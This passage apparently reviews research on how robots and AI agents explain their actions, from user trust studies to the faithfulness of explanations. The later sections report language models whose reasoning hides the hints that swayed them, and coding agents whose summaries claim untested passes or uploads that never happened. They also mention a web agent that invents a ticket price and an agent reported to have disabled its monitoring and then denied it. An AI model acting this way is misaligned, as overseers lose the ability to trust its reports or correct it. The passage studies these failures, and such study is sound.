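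In the food study, people who worked alone made 46% of their decisions correctly, compared with 68% for those who received an AI recommendation and 74% for those who also received an explanation. Most of the improvement therefore came from the recommendation. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did about as well as if they had always agreed with it. The gain from explanations is uncertain, because only 19 people received recommendations alone and the published test appears to treat each person's 24 answers as independent.

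Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanation, and suggest that this group could sometimes receive a plain description of the agent's next action. Comparing the groups would then show whether the reasons in an explanation add anything to the description.

Studies use placebo explanations to test whether any reason would do. The idea goes back to an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93% if the researcher said they had "to make copies", a reason that applies to anyone using a copier.

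In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this effect with a nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. One group received no explanations. Another received placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third was told that the app uses the details to calculate the mother's calorie and nutrient needs.

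| People out of 10 who | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the study had included only the first and last groups, the real explanations would have looked very successful. The placebo group's results suggest that the content of the real explanations added little to trust or perceived understanding. But the groups are too small for firm conclusions, and the placebos were not completely empty. One of them assured people that the recommended meal would give them the best result, which may be why some chose the salad.

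Placebo explanations don't always increase trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image-classification experiment by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Bad explanations may do more harm when people can compare them with their own judgement, as they can with a song or a picture. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, so researchers need to measure it.

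Placebo explanations, which give no real information, are most useful in studies of trust, satisfaction and reliance. They shouldn't help anyone predict a robot's next move, so studies of prediction may only need a comparison group without explanations. All groups should also hear the same description of the system beforehand, because ratings may change if only one group is told its robot is "explainable". *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports that expecting help from an AI can change people's results even when they get none.

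### How many people a study needs

When two measures disagree, one reason may be that the study was too small to detect a difference on one of them. Suppose researchers want to compare trust in two separate groups, one with explanations and one without. They use the usual 5% threshold for significance and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). If d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

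n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. If trust scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, a difference of 0.4 points is half a standard deviation, so d = 0.5. The formula gives 63 people per group, and a more exact calculation gives 64, or 128 across both groups.

| People per group | Smallest difference detected with 80% power (in standard deviations) |
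|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 35 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 0.5 |
| 394 | 0.2 |

With 35 people per group, about as many as in Winikoff's study of robots and drones, researchers have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If such a study finds no significant effect on trust, there may still be a moderate effect in either direction.

This also affects how to read Madumal and colleagues' results. Judging by their confidence interval, causal explanations improved prediction scores by almost 0.9 standard deviations compared with no explanation, a difference that a study with groups of 30 can usually detect. The difference in perceived understanding was only about a third of a point on a five-point scale. It may be real but too small for the study to detect, in which case the two measures disagree less than they seem to.

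Studies need fewer participants if each person tries both versions, because differences between people then matter less. If participants' two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 34 people are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. But what people learn from one explanation may help them with the next. Alternating the order, as Buçinca and colleagues did, balances this effect between the two explanations but doesn't remove it.

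### Should explanations raise trust?

Many studies count higher trust as a success. This makes sense if the agent is good and people trust it too little. Someone who refuses to follow a reliable guide robot gets no benefit from it, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that willingness to adopt a system may be the most direct test of its performance. But a placebo, or a false explanation that hides a fault, would also count as a success if it raised trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

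A better aim than raising trust is for trust to match the agent's reliability. When Madumal and colleagues found no significant effect on trust, one possible reason they considered was that their agent wasn't a trustworthy StarCraft II player. If so, an explanation that raised trust would have been a bad one. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish between justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, and point out that one person can have all four towards the same system in different situations.

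Average trust scores can't show whether trust is justified. Suppose a delivery robot takes the right route 95% of the time in empty corridors but only 60% of the time in crowds, and people rate their trust in it as 4 out of 5 in both places. A good explanation might raise this to 5 in corridors and lower it to 3 in crowds. People would know better when to step in, but their average trust would still be 4, so a study that reported only the average would show no effect.

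Researchers can instead record how often people rely on the agent when it is right and when it is wrong. In the food study, people trusted the ingredient lists more, but this measure showed that the lists made them worse at catching mistakes. Accuracy over all decisions did not show this because the AI was usually right.

To measure this, a study needs an agent that sometimes fails. Stumpf and colleagues suggest three errors in 20 cases for a study of medical images, since more might make people give up on the system. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports experiments in which participants' trust depended on both the accuracy they had been told to expect and the accuracy they saw. An explanation is useful if it helps people recognise where the agent is likely to fail before they have seen it fail there.

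## What have tests closer to real use found?

Explanations have mostly helped in tests closer to real use, although they have improved what people reported more than how they behaved. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling people about their surroundings, such as an obstacle ahead, and less from explaining how the machine chose its action. All of these tests are still artificial in some way. For example, a driving simulator poses no danger, and a person may secretly be controlling the robot.

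### A car that brakes by itself

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages with 64 students in a driving simulator. The students sat in half of a Ford Mustang facing three large screens and drove a 12 km course for about half an hour. They steered, but the car braked by itself when it was about to hit something, such as debris or a jaywalker.

Three of the four groups heard a voice just before the car braked, and the fourth heard nothing. Of those three, one heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), one heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and one heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").

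The researchers recorded six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The only significant difference was in how often drivers strayed over the edge of the road. Those who heard only that the car was braking strayed 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Among drivers who heard nothing about braking, hearing the reason made no difference. The study suggests that announcing an action without a reason can do harm, and that adding the reason prevents this. It doesn't show that giving a reason makes driving safer than silence.

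Koo and colleagues think the message "Car is braking" encourages drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which the car wasn't controlling. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The published statistics correspond to a p-value of about 0.011, which would rise to about 0.065 after correcting for six measures. Each group also had only 16 drivers, all aged 18 to 27.

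Drivers who heard a reason also rated the car slightly higher on how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed (24.3, against 21.4 for the others). The scores appear to be sums of four ratings from 1 to 10, and dominance may not be a desirable trait in a car. The researchers report that the combined message made drivers feel worst, even though those who heard it drove most safely. However, the published averages support the finding about feelings only if the scale ran opposite to the paper's description.

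In Wang's simulator study, drivers preferred more information but may have reacted to hazards more slowly when they got it. Neither in this study nor in Koo and colleagues' did the messages people liked go with the best driving. However, more information went with better driving in Koo and colleagues' study and possibly worse driving in Wang's. The amount of information may explain this difference, since Koo and colleagues' longest message had only seven words.

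### Passengers on real roads

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested explanations for passengers of highly automated vehicles, who don't steer and may be reading or watching a film. They ran the tests in actual vehicles, using mixed reality to add graphics to what passengers saw. The graphics showed what the car had detected, what it was paying attention to, or both, and appeared either all the time or only in risky situations.

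Showing passengers what the car had detected improved their trust, their awareness of the situation, and their ratings of safety and usability without adding to their mental load, even though it did not explain why the car behaved as it did. Limiting explanations to risky moments was particularly useful when passengers were getting too much information.

This may not conflict with the simulator study, where giving the reason made the difference. The reason in that study, "Obstacle ahead", only reported what the car had detected, and the graphics gave passengers much the same information. Neither study explained how the car weighed its options, such as why it braked instead of swerving. The results suggest that people benefit from knowing what a car has detected, but they don't show whether hearing more would help.

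Testing on real roads provided real traffic and car movement, but the main results are still about what passengers felt. This is hard to avoid because passengers do little that researchers could measure.

In *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), passengers rode on real roads in a car with a hidden human driver and reported when they wanted an explanation and what it should contain. The car's motion and the passengers' physiological signals best predicted when they wanted one. Someone watching a video at home doesn't feel the car brake, so an online study may miss much of what makes people want an explanation.

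A hidden driver seems to be a reasonable substitute for a self-driving car in such studies. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Pai and colleagues that found no significant difference between the two in how passengers perceived the ride or behaved, though this doesn't prove that there is none. A human driver also won't mistake a shadow for a pedestrian, so passengers never have to make sense of that kind of software error.

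### Operators of unmanned vehicles

An operator who supervises several machines has to decide whether to accept an agent's advice, so researchers can measure those decisions as well as opinions. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants acted as operators and used a computer to send a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on missions. An agent recommended plans, and its first choice was wrong in three out of every eight missions.

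The experiment compared three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, the agent gave only basic information about its plans. At the second, it also explained its reasoning, and at the highest, it also described the outcomes it expected and how uncertain they were. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more when it disclosed more, and their workload did not increase.

This is a stronger result than higher ratings alone, because people had to notice when the agent was wrong. Still, no vehicles moved, and nobody's safety depended on the choice. The extra information may also have helped participants compare the plans themselves, whether or not they understood the agent any better. That may not matter to the operator, but it makes the result less informative about explanations specifically.

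In a 2024 systematic review of 17 experiments on disclosure, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found that disclosure had a promising effect on operators' awareness of the situation and on their performance, with no increase in mental workload. Other reviews link more disclosure to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher perceived workload.

Some later studies recruited people who do the job. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system that keeps ships from colliding or running aground. Van de Merwe reports in the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* that disclosure affected the navigators' situational awareness and performance, but not their mental workload. Professionals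 are clearly better participants than people who have just learned a computer task, although interpreting a display is only part of a navigator's work.

More information doesn't tire operators, although frequent spoken comments overwhelmed sighted people following a guide robot. One likely reason for the difference is that operators can look at a display when they need it and ignore it the rest of the time, which is much harder with a voice.

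### A guide robot that speaks

In *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People*, Kim, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested a guide robot with 18 of its intended users, all of whom were blind or had low vision. Fifteen used a white cane and three had guide dogs.

Participants held a rigid handle and followed a four-legged robot, about the size of a Labrador, to a toilet and back. The robot spoke in one direction and was silent in the other, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants then compared each version with their usual cane or dog on 11 questions, scored from -2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). The silent robot averaged +0.67 and the speaking one +1.48, based on answers from 14 of the 18 people.

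Speech clearly made the robot more appealing, but much of what it said wasn't an explanation of its behaviour. Participants also rated how useful they found each kind of remark:

| What the robot said | Mean usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|
| It was avoiding an obstacle, possibly a trash can | 5.0 |
| There was a wet-floor warning | 5.0 |
| They were passing an exit | 5.0 |
| They were leaving the room and entering a hallway | 4.9 |
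| It was going forward | 4.6 |
| There was a vending machine on the left | 4.5 |
| The weather looked good | 4.3 |

Only the first of these gives a reason for a movement. A robot that only described its surroundings might have scored just as well. The ratings are also so high that they hardly distinguish vital information from small talk.

A few participants were more critical, and two rated the direction announcements 1 out of 5. One participant found them redundant because the handle already showed which way the robot was going, and another expected constant updates to become tiring. Someone else suggested earbuds so that other people wouldn't hear the robot.

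The participants and the physical task were realistic, but a hidden operator controlled the robot, and the researchers had written its remarks in advance. The robot therefore couldn't mistake a person for a trash can or announce an exit that wasn't there. The speech test also relied entirely on ratings. One participant said the speech made walking safer, but the researchers did not report whether people hesitated less or bumped into fewer things.

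### A robot arm that says what it is unsure of

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested whether an explanation helps people teach a robot. Twelve people taught a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table by guiding it with their hands. The arm was supposed to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and to stay away from a laptop and from people.

A robot that learns this way has to work out how much each aim matters from the paths that people show it. If the mug passes the laptop at a different distance each time, the teacher may not care about the laptop, or may have been busy keeping the mug upright. Merker and colleagues describe the problem with a formula for the probability that a person demonstrates a path τ:

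P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) measures the path with respect to aim i, such as its distance from the laptop. θᵢ is how much the person cares about that aim, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it during the demonstration. If βᵢ is close to zero, the path contains no information about θᵢ. With their method, the robot looks for aims on which the demonstrations vary unusually widely, tells the person which one it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations.

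In the experiment, each person taught the robot under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed how it would currently move the mug, or named the aim it was unsure about, such as how to handle the distance to the laptop. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the paths the robot chose.

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Change in quality of chosen paths | Workload | People who preferred it |
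|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | -0.018 | 28.1 | 2 of 12 |
| Showed its current behaviour | -0.016 | 28.3 | 5 of 12 |
| Named the aim it was unsure about | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 of 12 |

Only the explanation led to an improvement, and it did significantly better than each of the other conditions (p < 0.001). The gain was small, about 2% of the range between the best and worst paths in the test set. Workload did not differ significantly between conditions, and people liked watching the robot's current behaviour as much as hearing the explanation. Some found it easier to correct a movement they had just seen.

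The explanation helped largely because of how the robot could then use the demonstrations. After asking about the laptop, the robot could assume that people were paying attention to the laptop and give those demonstrations more weight for that aim. Without this weighting, the explanation condition's result was -0.017, no better than the others. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

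That second comparison slightly favours the other two conditions, because a robot that hasn't asked about the laptop has no good reason to assume that people were thinking about it. People also changed their demonstrations, concentrating on the aim the robot had named and taking less care over the others. People who instead watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified the problem. The explanation therefore directed people's attention, but the robot had to take this into account to learn anything from it.

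The most artificial part of the test was that the researchers chose which aim the explanation named, so it was always the right one. They tested the method for detecting neglected aims separately, with simulated people. In a real kitchen, the robot would sometimes ask about the wrong aim, and the weighting would then make it misread the new demonstrations. Participants also heard all four aims in advance, while someone teaching a robot at home may not have a clear list in mind.

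### A robot that talks with groups

*HiBRIDGE* tested a robot both in person and online, but only the online test included explanations. The robot decides whom to address and what kind of remark to make. One version decides in steps, such as choosing whether to start a new topic or respond to someone, and the other makes all the choices at once. *HiBRIDGE* examines whether the stepwise version is easier to explain.

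In an in-person test, 12 researchers and master's students, in six pairs, pretended to be in a shopping mall and talked with a small robot for about three minutes per version. The robot recognised speech and chose and spoke its replies without human control. Participants rated the stepwise version higher on all six questions, for example 4.00 against 3.42 for how appropriately it behaved, but none of the differences was significant.

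The online study used clips of these conversations. When its 20 participants compared the two kinds of explanation side by side, they chose the stepwise one 45 times, chose the other 23 times, and accepted both or neither 12 times. When they rated the explanations separately, satisfaction was slightly higher for the stepwise ones (3.59 against 3.34), but the difference was not significant.

Neither kind of explanation helped participants predict whom the robot would address or what it would say. The researchers point out that several replies are often reasonable at a given moment in a conversation, which makes prediction difficult. Participants had also seen the robot only briefly. Even so, their clear preference did not come with better predictions, which is a reason not to rely on preference alone.

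The study could easily have shown the explanations to the people who had just talked with the robot as well. They could have compared the stated reasons with what they had expected during the conversation, which someone watching a clip can't do in the same way.

### Do simpler tests give the same results?

None of these studies gave the same explanation to one group in a simple test and to another in a realistic one. The studies differ in explanations, machines and participants as well as realism, so it's hard to say how much realism changes the results.

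In both simple and realistic tests with cars, people have generally liked explanations. In a survey for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people believed that explanations would significantly improve their trust in an autonomous vehicle. Passengers on real roads reported more trust when they could see what the car had detected. In the simulator, however, hearing a reason raised drivers' opinion of the car by only about three points on a scale that seems to run to 40. People may well be right that explanations have a positive effect but overestimate its size.

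Tests at different levels of realism also suggest that having an explanation matters more than how detailed it is. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) reports an online experiment in which explanations made people more aware of the driving situation, but the level of explanation made no significant difference. In a driving simulator study by Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025), more specific explanations did not make passengers feel significantly safer. The operator experiments are an exception, probably because operators can use the details to choose a better plan.

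Which details are shown also matters. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* cites a comparison by Colley and colleagues in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. It also cites two studies in real vehicles that confirmed the value of showing what the car has detected and where it plans to go. These two studies are the best evidence here that a benefit found in simpler tests also occurs on the road, although they concern usefulness and experience more than safety.

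Effects on performance are less consistent. More disclosure helped the simulated operators, while more information may have slowed Wang's drivers. The group-conversation robot's explanations did not improve predictions, though causal explanations had done so in StarCraft II. The tasks are so different that realism may have little to do with the inconsistency. For example, an operator has time to study a plan, unlike a driver facing a jaywalker.

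The clearest reversal is still in the food study, where people's preferences when predicting the AI were the reverse of their preferences when making the decision themselves, though that AI isn't an agent. Changing the participants may also change the results. Most of the 18 people with visual impairments welcomed a talkative guide robot, as did the two in Young and colleagues' study, whereas the sighted participants in eye masks found frequent comments overwhelming. The two robots spoke differently, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a designer who had tested only sighted people could easily have made the robot too quiet for people with visual impairments.

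### Use over days and weeks

Tests of explanations over days or weeks of real use appear to be very rare. Most of the experiments described here gave people minutes or hours with a system. The three-day study in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* lasted longer, but its participants viewed a simulated car online. *HiBRIDGE* recommends longer and repeated interactions, because people need time to learn how a robot behaves.

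Explanations could become more or less useful over time. On a first ride, a passenger may want to know why the car has stopped at an empty crossing. After 50 rides, that explanation is a nuisance, but the passenger may now notice when the car does something unusual and want to hear about that. One participant in the guide-robot study wanted descriptions of unfamiliar places and would turn them off in familiar ones. Another said they had not yet built trust in the robot and were used to getting information from a cane. A single walk can't show whether that would change with more use.

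Studies of newcomers may therefore overestimate how much people want explained. The data in *TimelyTale*, for instance, are meant to represent passengers still unfamiliar with highly automated vehicles. An explanation system trained on these data might suit passengers in their first week but annoy them after that.

Longer use can also reveal problems that a short test misses. Baraka and Veloso, for example, learned only after CoBot entered service that people misread its red progress bar.

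Driverless taxis now make similar studies possible for cars. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports that users regard explanations of driving behaviour as a core requirement, and recommends letting them customise what triggers an explanation. This is evidence that riders want explanations, but not that explanations help them. A taxi company could study this by giving regular riders different explanations for a month and recording how often they turn the explanations off, ask for help or stop using the service.

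## Does the explanation match what the agent actually did?

Suppose a delivery robot stops in a hospital corridor just as a nurse comes round the corner, and says, "I stopped to let you pass." In fact, it had not detected anyone and stopped because its map had failed to load. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to the listener, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't state what actually caused the action.

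A user study can't detect a false explanation, because the nurse may like, trust and understand it anyway. Even a prediction test could miss it. If the map tends to fail at busy corners, someone who believes the false explanation will often predict correctly where the robot stops. To test faithfulness, researchers have to examine the program, or change a possible cause and see whether the robot's behavior changes.

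A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, makes this point about the reasoning that language models write out. If the robot stops because it mistakes a trolley for a person, "I stopped for a person" faithfully reflects that mistake, which an engineer needs to know about.

### Reasons from the program and reasons made up afterwards

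An explanation drawn from a goal-plan tree can give the agent's real reasons, because the agent used the same tree to choose its action. If the agent skipped Ann's office because the tree required her to be there and she wasn't, her absence is why it did so. Any preferences in the explanation are less certain. Winikoff's algorithm infers a preference whenever the agent had another option open, so if a program picks among open options at random, "I prefer kitchen coffee" describes a preference the software doesn't have. The wording can also overstate what the agent did. A condition named "door_clear" may mean only that a sensor detected nothing, which is a weaker claim than "I checked the doorway".

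Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, chose to generate explanations without linking them to the agent's program, and they state that these explanations need not reflect how the agent decided. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They turned 225 of the comments into rules for producing similar sentences, and trained a neural network to translate a game situation and a move into such a sentence. The result is roughly what a person might say after making the same move.

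The network picked the right kind of sentence for the situation 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map, compared with at most 20% for always using the most common kind. This shows that the sentences fit the game, but not whether they match the agent's decisions.

Fifty-three people then watched videos of three robots that made identical moves. One robot gave rationalisations, one announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. People were significantly more satisfied with the rationalisations than with either alternative. One participant praised being able to get into the robot's mind, although the reasons had come from human players.

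A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), compared two versions of the method. One used only the 7 × 7 grid of squares around the frog, which the researchers had found was enough for an agent to play well. The other used the whole board and produced more detailed rationales, which people tended to prefer. If the agent sees only the 7 × 7 grid, the preferred rationales can mention a log outside it that played no part in the agent's decision.

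### Testing the explanation of a learned agent

Researchers often test explanations of reinforcement learning agents by removing the information that supposedly mattered. Suppose a cleaning robot gives braking 6 points if a person is ahead and 1 more if the floor is wet, and always gives driving on 3 points. With a person ahead on a wet floor, braking scores 7 and driving on scores 3, so the robot brakes.

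One way to test an explanation of why a robot braked is to remove the cause it gives from the robot's input and check whether the robot still brakes. The explanation that it braked for a person passes, because braking scores only 1 point when the person is removed, and the robot drives on. The explanation that it braked because of the wet floor fails, because braking still wins by 6 points to 3 when the wet floor is removed.

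Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, automated such tests for explanations that rank the features of a situation by importance. They used five measures:

| Measure | What the program does | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | Blanks out the features ranked as important and counts how often the action stays the same | Low |
| AUM | Does the same with the features ranked as unimportant | High |
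| PGI | Adds a little noise to the important features and measures how much the agent's output changes | High |
| PGU | Does the same with the unimportant features | Low |
| RIS | Changes the input slightly and measures how much the explanation changes | Low |

The first four metrics measure fidelity, meaning how well the ranking matches what drives the agent. The last measures stability. If the agent's action stays the same in 20 of 100 situations after the program blanks out the important features, AIM is 0.2. Xiong and colleagues averaged the fidelity scores over different numbers of altered features.

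The measures can rank the same methods differently. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Xiong and colleagues' own method, TabularSHAP, had the best AIM (0.116) and AUM (0.693) of seven methods but came fifth on both noise measures. TabularLIME came first on both noise measures and fifth on AIM and AUM. Xiong and colleagues put less weight on the noise measures because noise can have unpredictable effects on a complex model, which is reasonable but also favours their own method.

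In Flappy Bird, where the agent usually does nothing, six of the seven methods failed. On average, the agent's action changed more often when the program blanked out features they had ranked as unimportant than when it blanked out features they had ranked as important. A user study might have missed this, because a list of important features can look sensible even when it is wrong.

Blanking has a weakness too. Xiong and colleagues typically replaced a feature with zero, but zero can be meaningful. The agent may treat a height of zero as a landing, so its action could change because it is reacting to a strange new situation.

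### Do language models reveal what influenced them?

The most common software agents are now built on language models. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This can be read as an explanation of what the agent did, but it may leave out something that influenced the model.

Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints towards a wrong answer. If it switched to the hinted answer, another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. One kind of hint only reordered the answers and was left out of this check. The other five gave 10,276 cases:

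| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The numbers depend a lot on the method. A different way of judging the same cases gave 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, whereas an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39%, probably in part because its hints were less explicit.

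In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of cases. Someone who reads only an agent's final message may therefore miss an influence that its reasoning mentions.

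*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no influence. A hint test is best at catching one kind of omission and can't establish that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. These tests also examine answers to exam questions, not the actions an agent takes.

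### Do agents act on their stated reasons?

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and asked separately whether the agent carries out the decision it states and whether that decision follows from its reasoning.

Agents nearly always did what they said they would do. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to mark its decision with a label, its action differed from that decision only 0.7% of the time. When a program instead guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning, the apparent mismatch was 26.4%, because the program often picked an option the agent had considered and rejected. A careless measure can therefore make an agent look far less faithful than it is.

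The reasoning was less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed about 17% to justify staying in. It stated a rule that required raising whenever its estimate was more than five points above the chance it needed, but then only called. Of 218 such violations, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule required. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut violations from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

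This is clearly inconsistent but not necessarily unfaithful. Haiku also wrote that its hand was too marginal for a raise, which may be the real reason. Readers would learn about this caution from the full text but would be misled if they saw only the rule.

#### Driving models

Some self-driving systems use one model to process camera images, write a reason and plan a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path depends on the reason. They edited the text, such as from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

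They also checked whether the unedited path ended on the side stated in the text. The table shows results for three models on the same driving scenes.

| Model | Effect of changing the stated decision (blanking the cameras = 100%) | Effect of deleting the text | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | Under 1% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

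AutoVLA's explanations usually matched its path but had little influence on it, possibly because the model also receives a driving instruction that could shape both. The two Alpamayo models responded more to a changed decision, but their stated direction matched their path no more often than chance. Some of those mismatches may be false alarms, since a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend can still end up further left. But left and right bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5's typical endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by only 1 cm.

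It isn't always a fault if editing an agent's written notes barely changes what it does. A car that sees a pedestrian should not speed up because someone has changed its notes. But the weak response does mean that the notes are a poor guide to what controls the car.

Manalu and colleagues also digitally removed an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always follow the new text. They don't report how often this happened.

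Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to train a driving model to be more consistent. They checked whether its description fitted the scene, whether each step of its reasoning followed from the last, and whether its path fitted the reasoning. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a model trained only for accurate paths passed every check 43.4% of the time. Adding a reward for consistency raised this to 61.4%, but path error grew by about 4%.

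The language model Gemini both supplied the labels behind the reward and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfectly consistent text can still be a rationalisation. In 66 scenes with artificially added hazards, their model's text and path were both suitable in about five (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. In one scene, a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

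A model may also describe causes well without planning well. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which things in a scene affect the car. For example, a green light might be the reason the car is moving, while a parked van is irrelevant. The best model got 70.6% right, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not plan significantly better paths when the scene changed, although a comparison of so few models could easily miss a moderate relationship.

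Written reasoning seems to have more influence on agents that work entirely in text. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers gave agents in a simple grid world the start of the reasoning from a different decision and made them act on it. The agents' actions followed the transplanted reasoning. But the agents sometimes chose the wrong action even when they had the information they needed.

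### Do agents report accurately what they did?

Users often see only the summary an agent writes at the end. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with automatic logs from 5,851 sessions in which agents wrote software for real developers. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims. On average, the summary referred to 9.4% of the actions.

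An explanation can reasonably omit most actions, since few readers want to read about every file an agent opened. False claims are more serious. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes when the log contained no upload.

The researchers hand-checked 99 claims that simple text matching could not link to an action, and found support in the log for only 36. The share of supported claims is probably higher among all claims. A language model that judged the same 99 claims accepted 66, which suggests that an AI auditing another AI's reports may accept unsupported claims.

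Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their summaries drift back towards the plan. The evidence is weaker than it looks because part of the relationship they found is built into their index. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the summary has in common with the plan is also in the log, so the summary can't score as closer to the plan than to the log.

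Agents can also give false accounts of what they did. ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026) that one OpenAI agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

Good tests of language models that explain robot logs are rare. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that robotics research still needs a robust way to assess explanations. Besch and colleagues' test of their wheelchair-mounted arm comes closest, because it compared the model's answers with the known reasons an action was unavailable.

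#### Can people find the errors themselves?

Giving people the full record doesn't solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent made up a child's ticket price when it could not find one, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed a record that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

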